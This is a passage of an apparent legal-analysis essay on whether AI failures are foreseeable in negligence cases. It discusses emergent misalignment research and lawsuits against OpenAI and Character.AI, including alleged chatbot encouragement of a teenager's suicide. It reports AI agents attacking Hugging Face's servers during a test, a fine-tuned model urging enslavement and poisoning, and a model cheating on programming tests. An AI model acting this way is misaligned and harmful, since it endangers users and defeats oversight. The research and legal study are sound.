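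Once an investigator has named an AI's motive, the precaution that fits it can also look obvious. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, METR investigated their behavior and reasoning. In August it concluded that the agents seemed to want mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. If they were after the answers, the lesson is to keep the answers out of reach, but if they wanted to understand the scorer, OpenAI might have done better to explain it to them. A court may not need to settle which motive they had, because a developer could foresee, without knowing their motive, that agents in a hacking test might attack an outside target.

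### A result that surprised its discoverers

There is an unusually good record of what experts thought before and after one AI failure, emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a nonprofit research group, gave that name to a result they published in February 2025. They had fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained it further on a small, specialized dataset. Each of the 6,000 examples paired a programming request with code that had a security flaw, with no indication that the code was insecure.

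The model learned to write insecure code, as the researchers expected. It also said that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazis, and suggested that a user who was tired of her husband should poison him. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), it gave such answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never did. The effect didn't appear in models trained on secure code, or in models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes.

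In *finding emergent misalignment*, Betley attributes the discovery largely to luck. He was studying whether a model could describe the code it had learned to write when he happened to ask how well it was aligned with human values. He says he doesn't know why he asked. When the model gave itself a low rating, his wife and colleague Anna Sztyber-Betley suggested checking whether this was true, and one of their next questions produced a hostile answer. The published wording of that question produces one only about 5% of the time, so someone would need to ask it 14 times for a better than even chance of finding the problem. The effect was also very weak with 2,000 training examples instead of 6,000, so a smaller experiment would probably have missed it.

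Before publishing, the team also tested how predictable the result was. Owain Evans, who leads Truthful AI, said the team gave researchers a long list of possible experimental results, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the hostility to humans.

This survey is good evidence that experts didn't foresee emergent misalignment because they answered without knowing the results. It can't measure hindsight bias by itself because it had no comparison group that knew the results.

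### OpenAI's explanation

Four months later, OpenAI proposed a cause in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). The paper starts by showing that the effect wasn't limited to code. Training GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, money or car maintenance also made it broadly misaligned. After training on bad car advice, it suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. A company that trains a home-repair chatbot on unreliable repair guides would be doing something worryingly similar.

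The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model before and after fine-tuning. From 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most on questions that brought out the bad behavior. They turned each one up and down and kept the 10 with the strongest effect. The most powerful responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed the misbehavior in the fine-tuned models.

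Wang and colleagues infer that a model learns many characters, or personas, from the text in its original training, including some malicious ones. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens a malicious persona because such a character would be more likely to give those answers. This strengthens the persona's other habits too, which is why a model fine-tuned only to write bad code may start to talk about enslaving people.

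The toxic persona feature could sometimes give early warning of misalignment. When the researchers mixed good and bad training examples, the model's misalignment score stayed at zero until at least a quarter of the health advice, or three quarters of the code, was bad. But the feature became noticeably more active when only 5% was bad. It also became more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tests. That model scored zero on the main test of misalignment, but other tests showed it had become more deceptive.

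Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they already knew what misbehavior they were looking for and had questions that brought it out. When they repeated the first step using only the training data instead of those questions, the most relevant features were among the 100 whose activity had risen most. A developer who knew nothing about emergent misalignment would still have had to recognize which of the 100 mattered. The researchers didn't know how well the next step, finding which features caused the trouble, would work without the test questions.

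Further training on no more than 200 examples of secure code removed the misalignment. In a lawsuit over a model with this fault, such a small fix would make the burden in the Hand formula look tiny, and the developer would seem careless for not applying it. But before February 2025, nobody had published a reason to take even this small precaution.

### Whether the result now looks obvious

According to the persona explanation, a model that learns to do one bad thing starts acting like a bad character, as a reader of novels might expect. That can easily make the result seem like common sense. Maarten Buyl, a computer scientist who wasn't involved in the research, told Quanta Magazine that the result validated an increasingly common intuition that alignment methods are superficial. But he was also shocked that such a small dataset, which wasn't even explicitly malicious, could have this effect.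 People can suspect for years that alignment methods are superficial and still not foresee this particular result.

Later researchers have called the effect predictable. Li and colleagues used the original model's activations to measure how close 822 test prompts were to the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning, the closest prompts tended to produce the most harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and data. (A correlation of −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance rose.) *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) also reports that activations from before fine-tuning could predict alignment scores afterwards.

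Li and colleagues use "predictable" to mean that all the information in this calculation existed before the fine-tuning. But they chose prompts that could plausibly receive a harmful answer, and reported the layer of each model where the correlation was strongest. They had also seen the harmful answers before they found the relationship. The relationship indicates which prompts are most dangerous if the training makes a model misaligned, but a developer in 2024 would first have needed to suspect that the training could cause misalignment.

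Li and colleagues also dispute the persona explanation. When they told models to act evil, or showed them examples of evil answers, harmfulness did not consistently fall with distance from the training data. They also tried to remove misalignment from a model trained on bad medical advice, using a pattern of activations from a model trained on insecure code. This raised the first model's misalignment rate from 4.5% to 15.3%. If both models had acquired the same evil persona, the rate should have fallen.

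The two explanations partly contradict each other, yet either could convince a juror that the failure was inevitable. The feeling that a failure is obvious in retrospect is therefore poor evidence even that the explanation is correct.

The effect is also far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found it consistently in only 2 of 12 models with published parameters. A developer who had confidently predicted it for one of these models would usually have been wrong. It appeared late, after the model had nearly mastered the narrow task, so stopping training earlier could often prevent it. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that it is an "avoidable training artifact" rather than an unforeseen risk. That description may be fair to a developer who has read their paper, but their findings don't show that anyone in 2024 could have avoided the effect on purpose.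 *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that the measured rate depends on the data, the model and the details of training.

The best way to test whether such failures are obvious is to ask for predictions before training. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote more than 5,000 forecasting questions covering 17 models, 32 sets of training data and 16 types of failure. A forecaster sees a sample of the data and a description of the model, then estimates the chance that training will make a given failure substantially more common.

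Leading AI models did badly when asked directly to predict failures. In a balanced set of cases, where guessing would be right half the time, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%. Both models came out long after emergent misalignment was discovered and had probably encountered papers about it in training. The questions also told them which failure to consider, a clue a real developer wouldn't have. Human experts might do better, but these results make it hard to argue that anyone who reads the training data should see the failure coming.

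A more elaborate system, which combined an AI's reading of the data with failure rates from earlier models, was right 69.7% of the time. That is progress, but the warnings would still be hard to use. Training caused the failure in about 22% of the test cases. If the system is equally accurate for failures and non-failures, then out of 100 cases it would correctly flag about 15 of the 22 failures and wrongly flag about 24 of the 78 others, so more than half of its warnings would be false alarms. But jurors in a lawsuit over one of the 15 would see only a warning that came true.

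### Fabricated citations as a calculable failure

Some writers argue that explaining how AI systems fail makes their failures legally foreseeable. In *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (March 2026), Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues make this argument about chatbots that invent court decisions. They say these inventions are partly a calculable consequence of the model's architecture and should count as a "foreseeable engineering risk".

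The researchers' calculation uses a greatly simplified model that always picks the highest-scoring output. The model works with four types of content: neutral facts, correct legal analysis, an unusual legal question and fabricated law. The researchers assign each type a position in space. As the model writes, it keeps a weighted average (x, y) of the positions of everything in the conversation so far. It then scores each type by comparing that type's position with the average.

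Correct analysis has the position (0.8, 0) and fabrication has (0.9, 0.5), so the model starts fabricating when

0.9x + 0.5y > 0.8x.

In Restrepo and colleagues' example, the model repeats some facts and then produces six units of correct analysis. By then the average is about (0.590, −0.107), which gives correct analysis a score of 0.472 and fabrication a score of 0.477. The next unit is an invented case. The researchers warn that a lawyer who checks the first few paragraphs and finds them accurate may stop checking just before the model goes wrong.

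The timing of the switch depends on positions that the researchers chose. If they had placed fabrication at (0.8, 0.5) instead of (0.9, 0.5), its score would have been 0.8x + 0.5y. Because y is always negative in this example, that score is lower than the 0.8x for correct analysis, and the model would never have invented a case. The calculation shows that a sudden switch is possible in this kind of system, but not when or whether a real chatbot will make one. Restrepo and colleagues acknowledge that real models have many layers and billions of parameters, but they argue that the behavior of the simple version survives in the full system. To support this claim, someone would need to measure the positions in a real model, predict when it will start fabricating, and compare the prediction with new outputs.

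The dates also weaken the argument about foreseeability. The physics behind the model appeared in April 2025, so no lawyer could have used it before then. But lawyers didn't need it by mid-2023, because a judge had sanctioned two lawyers for a brief that cited six nonexistent decisions, and publicity about the case had warned others that chatbots invent citations. Restrepo and colleagues accept that courts can punish unverified citations under existing rules without their theory. Lawyers can foresee fabrication because it has happened repeatedly, whether or not anyone can calculate it.

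### From "explicable now" to "foreseeable then"

If an AI failure counted as foreseeable because it can be explained afterward, so would most accidents in other fields. Investigators can often explain a bridge collapse or a plane crash in detail, even when it taught engineers something new. If every failure with a physical cause were foreseeable, the foreseeability requirement would exclude almost nothing.

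A plaintiff can make a much stronger argument by using an explanation to show what the developer should have tested. Rane says flaws in AI systems are often hard to see unless someone looks for them, and that technical research can help show whether creators looked properly or were willfully blind. If an expert shows that the man's chatbot learned its advice from repair guides full of wiring errors, the company can't simply call the answer an unpredictable accident, because it chose the guides and could have paid an electrician to read the sections on wiring.

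The key question is whether a way to test for the failure and a warning about it both existed before release. The test alone is of limited use, since any developer could have asked its model about enslaving humans in 2024 but had no reason to ask after training it to write code. A warning may not help if there is no practical way to test for the danger, though it might still give the developer a reason to delay or restrict the product.

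What developers could have foreseen about emergent misalignment changed quickly. By 2023, researchers had shown that fine-tuning could weaken a model's safety training, even when the new data was harmless. This was a reason to repeat the usual safety tests, but not to expect that training a model on insecure code would make it hostile to humans. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) later showed that common remedies, such as adding good data, can leave misbehavior that appears only in certain contexts. A developer who applied such a remedy in 2025 and whose model then passed the standard tests may have had good reason to believe that the problem was gone.

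| When a developer fine-tuned its model | What published research had shown | A test it might reasonably have run |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Fine-tuning can weaken safety training | Repeat the usual safety tests |
| Spring 2025 | Training on insecure code can cause broad misbehavior | Ask questions unrelated to the training data |
| Summer 2025 | Bad advice can do the same, and internal features may give early warning | Check the advice for errors, and monitor the features if it has access to them |
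| Summer 2026 | Common remedies can hide the problem | Repeat the tests in many different contexts |

The last column is a rough guide, because a court wouldn't expect a small home-repair company to read every new paper as closely as OpenAI does. A company that rents a model from another developer usually can't inspect the model's internal features, but it can still ask the model questions unrelated to the fine-tuning afterward, which costs very little.

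An explanation should also lead to a precaution that someone could have chosen without knowing about the accident. If the man's expert traces the bad answer to one sentence among 50,000 pages of repair guides, the jury should consider the cost of having an electrician check all the electrical material, because before the accident nobody knew which sentence to delete.

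## How lawsuits and rulings describe the risk

Mark Walters, an American radio host, lost a lawsuit against OpenAI in 2025 partly because he never named a precaution the company should have taken. Two days later, a court let a case about a teenager's death proceed. These two cases and two newer suits against OpenAI show how lawyers and judges describe the risk of a chatbot's output.

### One false statement about one man

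Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarize a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT produced a summary that falsely linked Walters to embezzlement (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*). Riehl was suspicious and knew within 90 minutes that the summary was wrong. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, the publication of a false statement that damages someone's reputation. According to Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*, Judge Tracie Cason of a Georgia state court granted OpenAI summary judgment on May 19, 2025, which a judge does when the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide.

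A defamation claim differs from a claim that carelessness broke someone's hip, but it can also depend on negligence. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that the court compares the defendant with a reasonable publisher who has the skill and experience normal in the profession. Cason's reasoning therefore applies to the home-repair chatbot only by analogy.

She gave three independent reasons for her decision. Riehl had seen OpenAI's warnings and knew that ChatGPT made things up, so a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the summary as fact. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. He had also conceded that he suffered no actual damages.

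The ABA Journal reports that, on fault, Walters's lawyer argued that a prudent man would not "unleash a system on the public that makes up random false statements about others". This argument relies on the scale of deployment, since OpenAI knew that ChatGPT would eventually say something false about somebody. Cason rejected it, writing in passages quoted in Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that a publisher is not negligent merely because it knows it can make a mistake. Otherwise a developer would be strictly liable for every false output, "no matter the care it took".

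Walters needed evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done differently, but he offered none. He also didn't try to rebut OpenAI's expert, who testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors. The man with the broken hip could avoid Walters's mistake by producing evidence about the $0.10 check or the retraining.

Comparing a company with its industry is a weak test of care. Goldman notes that OpenAI more or less sets the industry's standard, so it may always meet it, while smaller companies struggle to. A company can also lead its industry and still leave out a cheap precaution. In the reasoning Goldman quotes, Cason relies on OpenAI's efforts and warnings and cites no failure rate, so she could reach her decision without estimating the probability of harm, the P in the Hand formula.

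Cason described the risk more narrowly when she considered actual malice, a stricter kind of fault that public figures must prove. It means publishing a statement while knowing that it is false or recklessly ignoring whether it is. According to the AEI, she found that Walters had not shown that anyone at OpenAI could have known in advance that this answer was likely to be wrong. The company's broader knowledge that ChatGPT made mistakes didn't prove a lack of care either, so OpenAI won under both descriptions.

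Walters also attacked OpenAI's warnings. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025) quotes him comparing the company to a neighborhood gossip who admits that a story may not be true and then tells it anyway. The warnings helped OpenAI in this case because the only reader had taken them seriously. But a man who climbed his ladder because he believed the chatbot's answer would not have known from a general warning about mistakes that this answer was wrong.

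The case is also a poor test of hindsight bias. The judge knew the output was false, but it had fooled nobody and caused Walters no loss, so no serious harm could make the error look more predictable or OpenAI's conduct look worse. Goldman considers the claim so weak that the ruling offers only limited lessons about other cases.

### A ruling that took the allegations as true

Sewell Setzer was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional people and celebrities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, but in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida mostly refused.

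The defendants argued that they had no special relationship with Setzer that would require them to prevent his suicide. The court noted that Garcia had cited no authority for the idea that the company's control over its app created such a relationship. But Florida law also recognizes a duty whenever a "human endeavor creates a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others" and the defendant can control that risk. Garcia had alleged enough to meet this test.

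This is a broad description of the harm, similar to the one Abungu wants judges to use when deciding duty. Garcia didn't have to show that anyone could have predicted what a particular chatbot would say to her son. She alleged that Google had refused in 2021 to release an earlier chatbot that Character.AI's founders had worked on, citing its safety and fairness policies, and that Google employees had worried users might "ascribe too much meaning to the text". If these allegations are true, the warnings came well before Setzer's death and are evidence of what the companies could foresee. But they concerned misplaced trust in general, and a jury would have had to decide how much they showed about the risk of suicide.

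The court also allowed claims that the app was a defective product, as long as they concerned its design rather than the ideas or expressions in it. Garcia complained, for example, that the app did not confirm users' ages or let them exclude indecent content. The randomness of the output matters less for such claims, because whether an app checks ages doesn't depend on the words the model generates. A jury can also ask what the check would have cost.

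Knowing the outcome can change how someone reads the messages in the case. In Setzer's last conversation, a chatbot playing a character from *Game of Thrones* asked him to "come home" to it. Anyone who knows what happened next will probably read this as an invitation to die. Someone who saw only those words, without knowing he had died, might take them for romantic role-play, though that would still be worrying in a conversation with a 14-year-old. A fair reader would also consider his earlier conversations, because Garcia alleged that the chatbots had discussed suicide with him.

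The ruling does not address whether hindsight would have biased a jury. The judge had to accept Garcia's factual allegations, including those about what the companies knew, and did not decide whether there had been a breach. The parties later settled, so no jury decided that question either.

Surviving a motion to dismiss doesn't predict who will win. Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case* reports that a court refused to dismiss Walters's case in January 2024. He lost 16 months later, when he had to produce evidence. Goldman warns in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early rulings such as the one in Garcia's case may give plaintiffs false hope.

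### Messages, counts and a claim of predictability

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They claim negligence and strict product liability. The allegations in their *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint*, filed by the law firm Edelson PC, combine quoted messages, counts of warning signs and a claim that the death was predictable.

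In the quoted messages, ChatGPT appears to accept and encourage Adam's despair. When he wrote that life was meaningless, it replied that this mindset "makes sense in its own dark way". The Raines allege that it later discouraged him from letting his family see how bad things were, discussed suicide methods and offered to draft a note.

The counts that both sides use measure different things.

| Count | Who gives it | What it leaves open |
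|---|---|---|
| 377 of Adam's messages flagged for self-harm | The Raines | Whether any person at OpenAI saw the flags |
| More than 200 mentions of suicide by Adam | The Raines | Whether he was describing a plan, a feeling or something else |
| 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT | The Raines | How many were warnings or offers of help |
| More than 100 times ChatGPT told Adam to seek help | OpenAI | What else ChatGPT wrote in the same conversations |

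Tyson & Mendes' *Raine v. OpenAI AI Product Liability Lawsuit* gives the first figure, as does PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI over teen's ChatGPT-assisted death*. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* gives the next two. A reply that provides a suicide hotline number also mentions suicide, so some messages may appear in both the Raines' count and OpenAI's. A lawyer could still present the 1,275 mentions as 1,275 harmful messages.

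The Raines also allege that Adam's use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, while messages with self-harm language increased tenfold. If "a few dozen" means about 30, total use also grew about tenfold, and the share of messages about self-harm may hardly have changed. That share would matter for estimating how often ChatGPT receives such messages, but a teenager who mentions hurting himself ten times as often gives more cause for concern even if his other messages increase just as much.

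The Raines say Adam's death was "the predictable result of deliberate design choices" and not a glitch or an unforeseen edge case. They allege that in May 2024 OpenAI replaced an instruction that ChatGPT refuse to discuss self-harm with one that told it to stay in the conversation. They also allege that in February 2025 OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content, while telling ChatGPT to take extra care. A court can check the dates and wording of these changes in OpenAI's records. Whether the changes made a death predictable is a separate question, and the Raines' lawyers answered it knowing that Adam had died.

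Two complaints from June 2026 present events in a similar order. Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) places a sympathetic reply about ending the pain just before the statement that Alice died hours later, then blames "deliberate design choices" in the next paragraph. The same organization's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) uses much the same order for a man who survived, and adds OpenAI's later admission about how the model tended to respond. Lawyers have good reason to write this way because they must connect the output with the injury and the design. But this order can strengthen hindsight bias, as an agent's log can. A later admission shows what OpenAI knew beforehand only if it rests on earlier records.

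OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. In a court filing reported by the insurance news site Carrier Management (2025), it said that a "full reading" of his chats supported its denial, and that he had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts going back several years. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause* adds that the company listed misuse and "unforeseeable use" among the possible causes.

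OpenAI is right that a few quotations can misrepresent thousands of chats, but its reply also helps the Raines argue that the harm was foreseeable. If ChatGPT told Adam to seek help more than 100 times, it repeatedly gave the response suited to a user in danger. His earlier suicidal thoughts may weaken the claim that ChatGPT caused his death, but once he had described them, they were also a reason to treat him with more care.

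### Repeated warnings and a single bad answer

The man who broke his hip had asked the home-repair chatbot one ordinary question and received one bad answer, so a company looking for users in danger would have had no reason to pick him out. If he had instead written back four times to say that the wires were giving him a tingle, and the chatbot had kept telling him to carry on, anyone could have seen that he was in danger without knowing about his fall. A company could have programmed its chatbot to respond to such messages.

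Several flags are much stronger evidence of danger than one. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 users is in serious danger, a rate similar to OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning in a week. Suppose also that a message from one of them is ten times as likely to be flagged as a message from anyone else. One flag raises the chance that a user is in danger from 0.1% to about 1%. If the flags are independent, three raise it to 50% and four to 91%.

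Real flags are not independent. A novelist writing about a suicidal character could set off hundreds of them for the same harmless reason, so 377 flags are much weaker evidence than 377 separate warnings. Combining different kinds of evidence is more informative. According to Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, the Raines allege that OpenAI's software also recognized injuries in photographs that Adam uploaded in March and April. A novelist would be less likely to upload such photographs.

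Adam's chats are in court because he died, just as the man's transcript is in court because he fell. But OpenAI's software had flagged Adam's messages before his death, so the flags are not a product of hindsight. They are evidence of what the company could have known about him before the harm. The man's transcript contains only the output that hurt him, with no such evidence.

Even so, jurors who know that Adam died may overestimate how well the flags predicted his death. To estimate the risk, they would need to know how many other users had similar records and how many of those users died. Suppose 10,000 users had as many flags as Adam and 10 of them died. Each user's risk of death would then be 1 in 1,000, so death would not have been the predictable result for any one of them.

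The company could still have been careless. If a court valued each death at $10 million, the expected loss was $10,000 per user. Paying a trained person $50 to review each user's conversations would be worthwhile if it prevented more than 1 in 200 of the deaths. The Raines therefore need to show that the warnings made the risk large enough to require a precaution that would probably have saved Adam, even if his death wasn't predictable in the everyday sense. OpenAI could reply that such reviews invade users' privacy or frighten people away from asking for help, and a fair calculation would include those harms.

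Unread flags can also count against OpenAI. The company couldn't defend itself just by showing that no employee had opened the file if a reasonable company would have had someone read the flags or had software act on them.

The Raines also allege that Adam's last photograph, which showed his preparations, scored 0% for self-harm risk. Jurors know what the photograph meant, so the score is bound to look absurd to them. A tool that checks one image at a time could make this mistake even if no one had been careless. But a person who had read the months of earlier messages would have found the photograph alarming that night. The relevant precaution may have been software that checks the whole conversation, and a jury would have to decide whether OpenAI could have built it in time.

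### Florida's case

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. WGCU's *Florida Attorney General Uthmeier says state files suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the claims include negligence, public nuisance and product liability. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI of ignoring warnings from inside and outside the company. OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to the Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026).

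The state relies on incidents from around the country rather than one person's conversation. This is better evidence that OpenAI could foresee a kind of harm, but a list of incidents doesn't show what share of all ChatGPT conversations they represent. One incident is the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people. Police say the accused gunman had asked ChatGPT about weapons and where on campus to attack. In response to a separate suit by a victim's family, OpenAI said ChatGPT had given factual answers that were widely available elsewhere and had not encouraged violence.

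If OpenAI is right about the answers, a count of false outputs would miss them. The danger came from who was asking and why. The warning signs also differ from those in Adam's chats, where he told ChatGPT outright that he was thinking of suicide. Hunters and crime writers ask about weapons too, and investigators who study a gunman's questions after a shooting may see a pattern that nobody would have noticed beforehand. They could test this by searching other users' conversations for the same pattern. If thousands of harmless people show it, it was a weak warning. A question about how to kill as many people as possible would be a much stronger warning, even if the user asked it only once.

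In late September 2026, Florida asked for emergency orders in the same case (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). The state wants the court to restrict how ChatGPT operates in Florida. *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* (Kveglis, 2026) reports that the state also wants OpenAI to stop developing new models until the company adds safety measures. *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026) reports that the state cites incidents in which OpenAI's systems escaped their constraints, hacked other organizations' servers and got into government websites.

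A judge can properly use these incidents to decide whether to restrict OpenAI in the future, because that decision depends on everything known now. But the incidents can't show what OpenAI should have foreseen before a shooting in April 2025. Since both questions belong to the same case, a judge or jury would have to use the recent incidents for one and ignore them for the other, a kind of separation Fischhoff's students were bad at.

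### Why these cases can't measure hindsight bias

None of these filings and rulings comes from a jury, so the claim that AI failures invite biased negligence verdicts is still a prediction.

In May 2025, OpenAI won a case in which nobody suffered, while Character Technologies failed to get a case over a boy's death dismissed. Cason weighed evidence that both sides had gathered, whereas the Florida court assumed that Garcia's allegations were true. The cases also involved different laws, products and claims about earlier warnings. Any of these differences could explain the results without hindsight bias or outcome bias.

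More lawsuits won't necessarily show how much hindsight bias affects verdicts. Families are much more likely to sue over a death than over an alarming conversation that ended well, so courts will mostly see the worst outcomes. Companies have the strongest reason to settle when they expect jurors to be harsh, so the cases that reach a verdict could make juries look more lenient than they would have been across all cases. Every juror in a real trial also knows about the injury, so there is no uninformed group for comparison.

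Researchers could use the court records to test for hindsight bias. They could take the conversations from a case like the Raines', up to a week before the death, and mix them with conversations from users who had just as many flags but came to no harm. One group of mock jurors would decide, without knowing the outcomes, in which cases the company should have stepped in. A second group would judge the same conversations after learning who had died. If the first group also thought the company should have acted, the warnings were clear at the time. If only the second group thought so, knowing about the deaths had changed its judgment.
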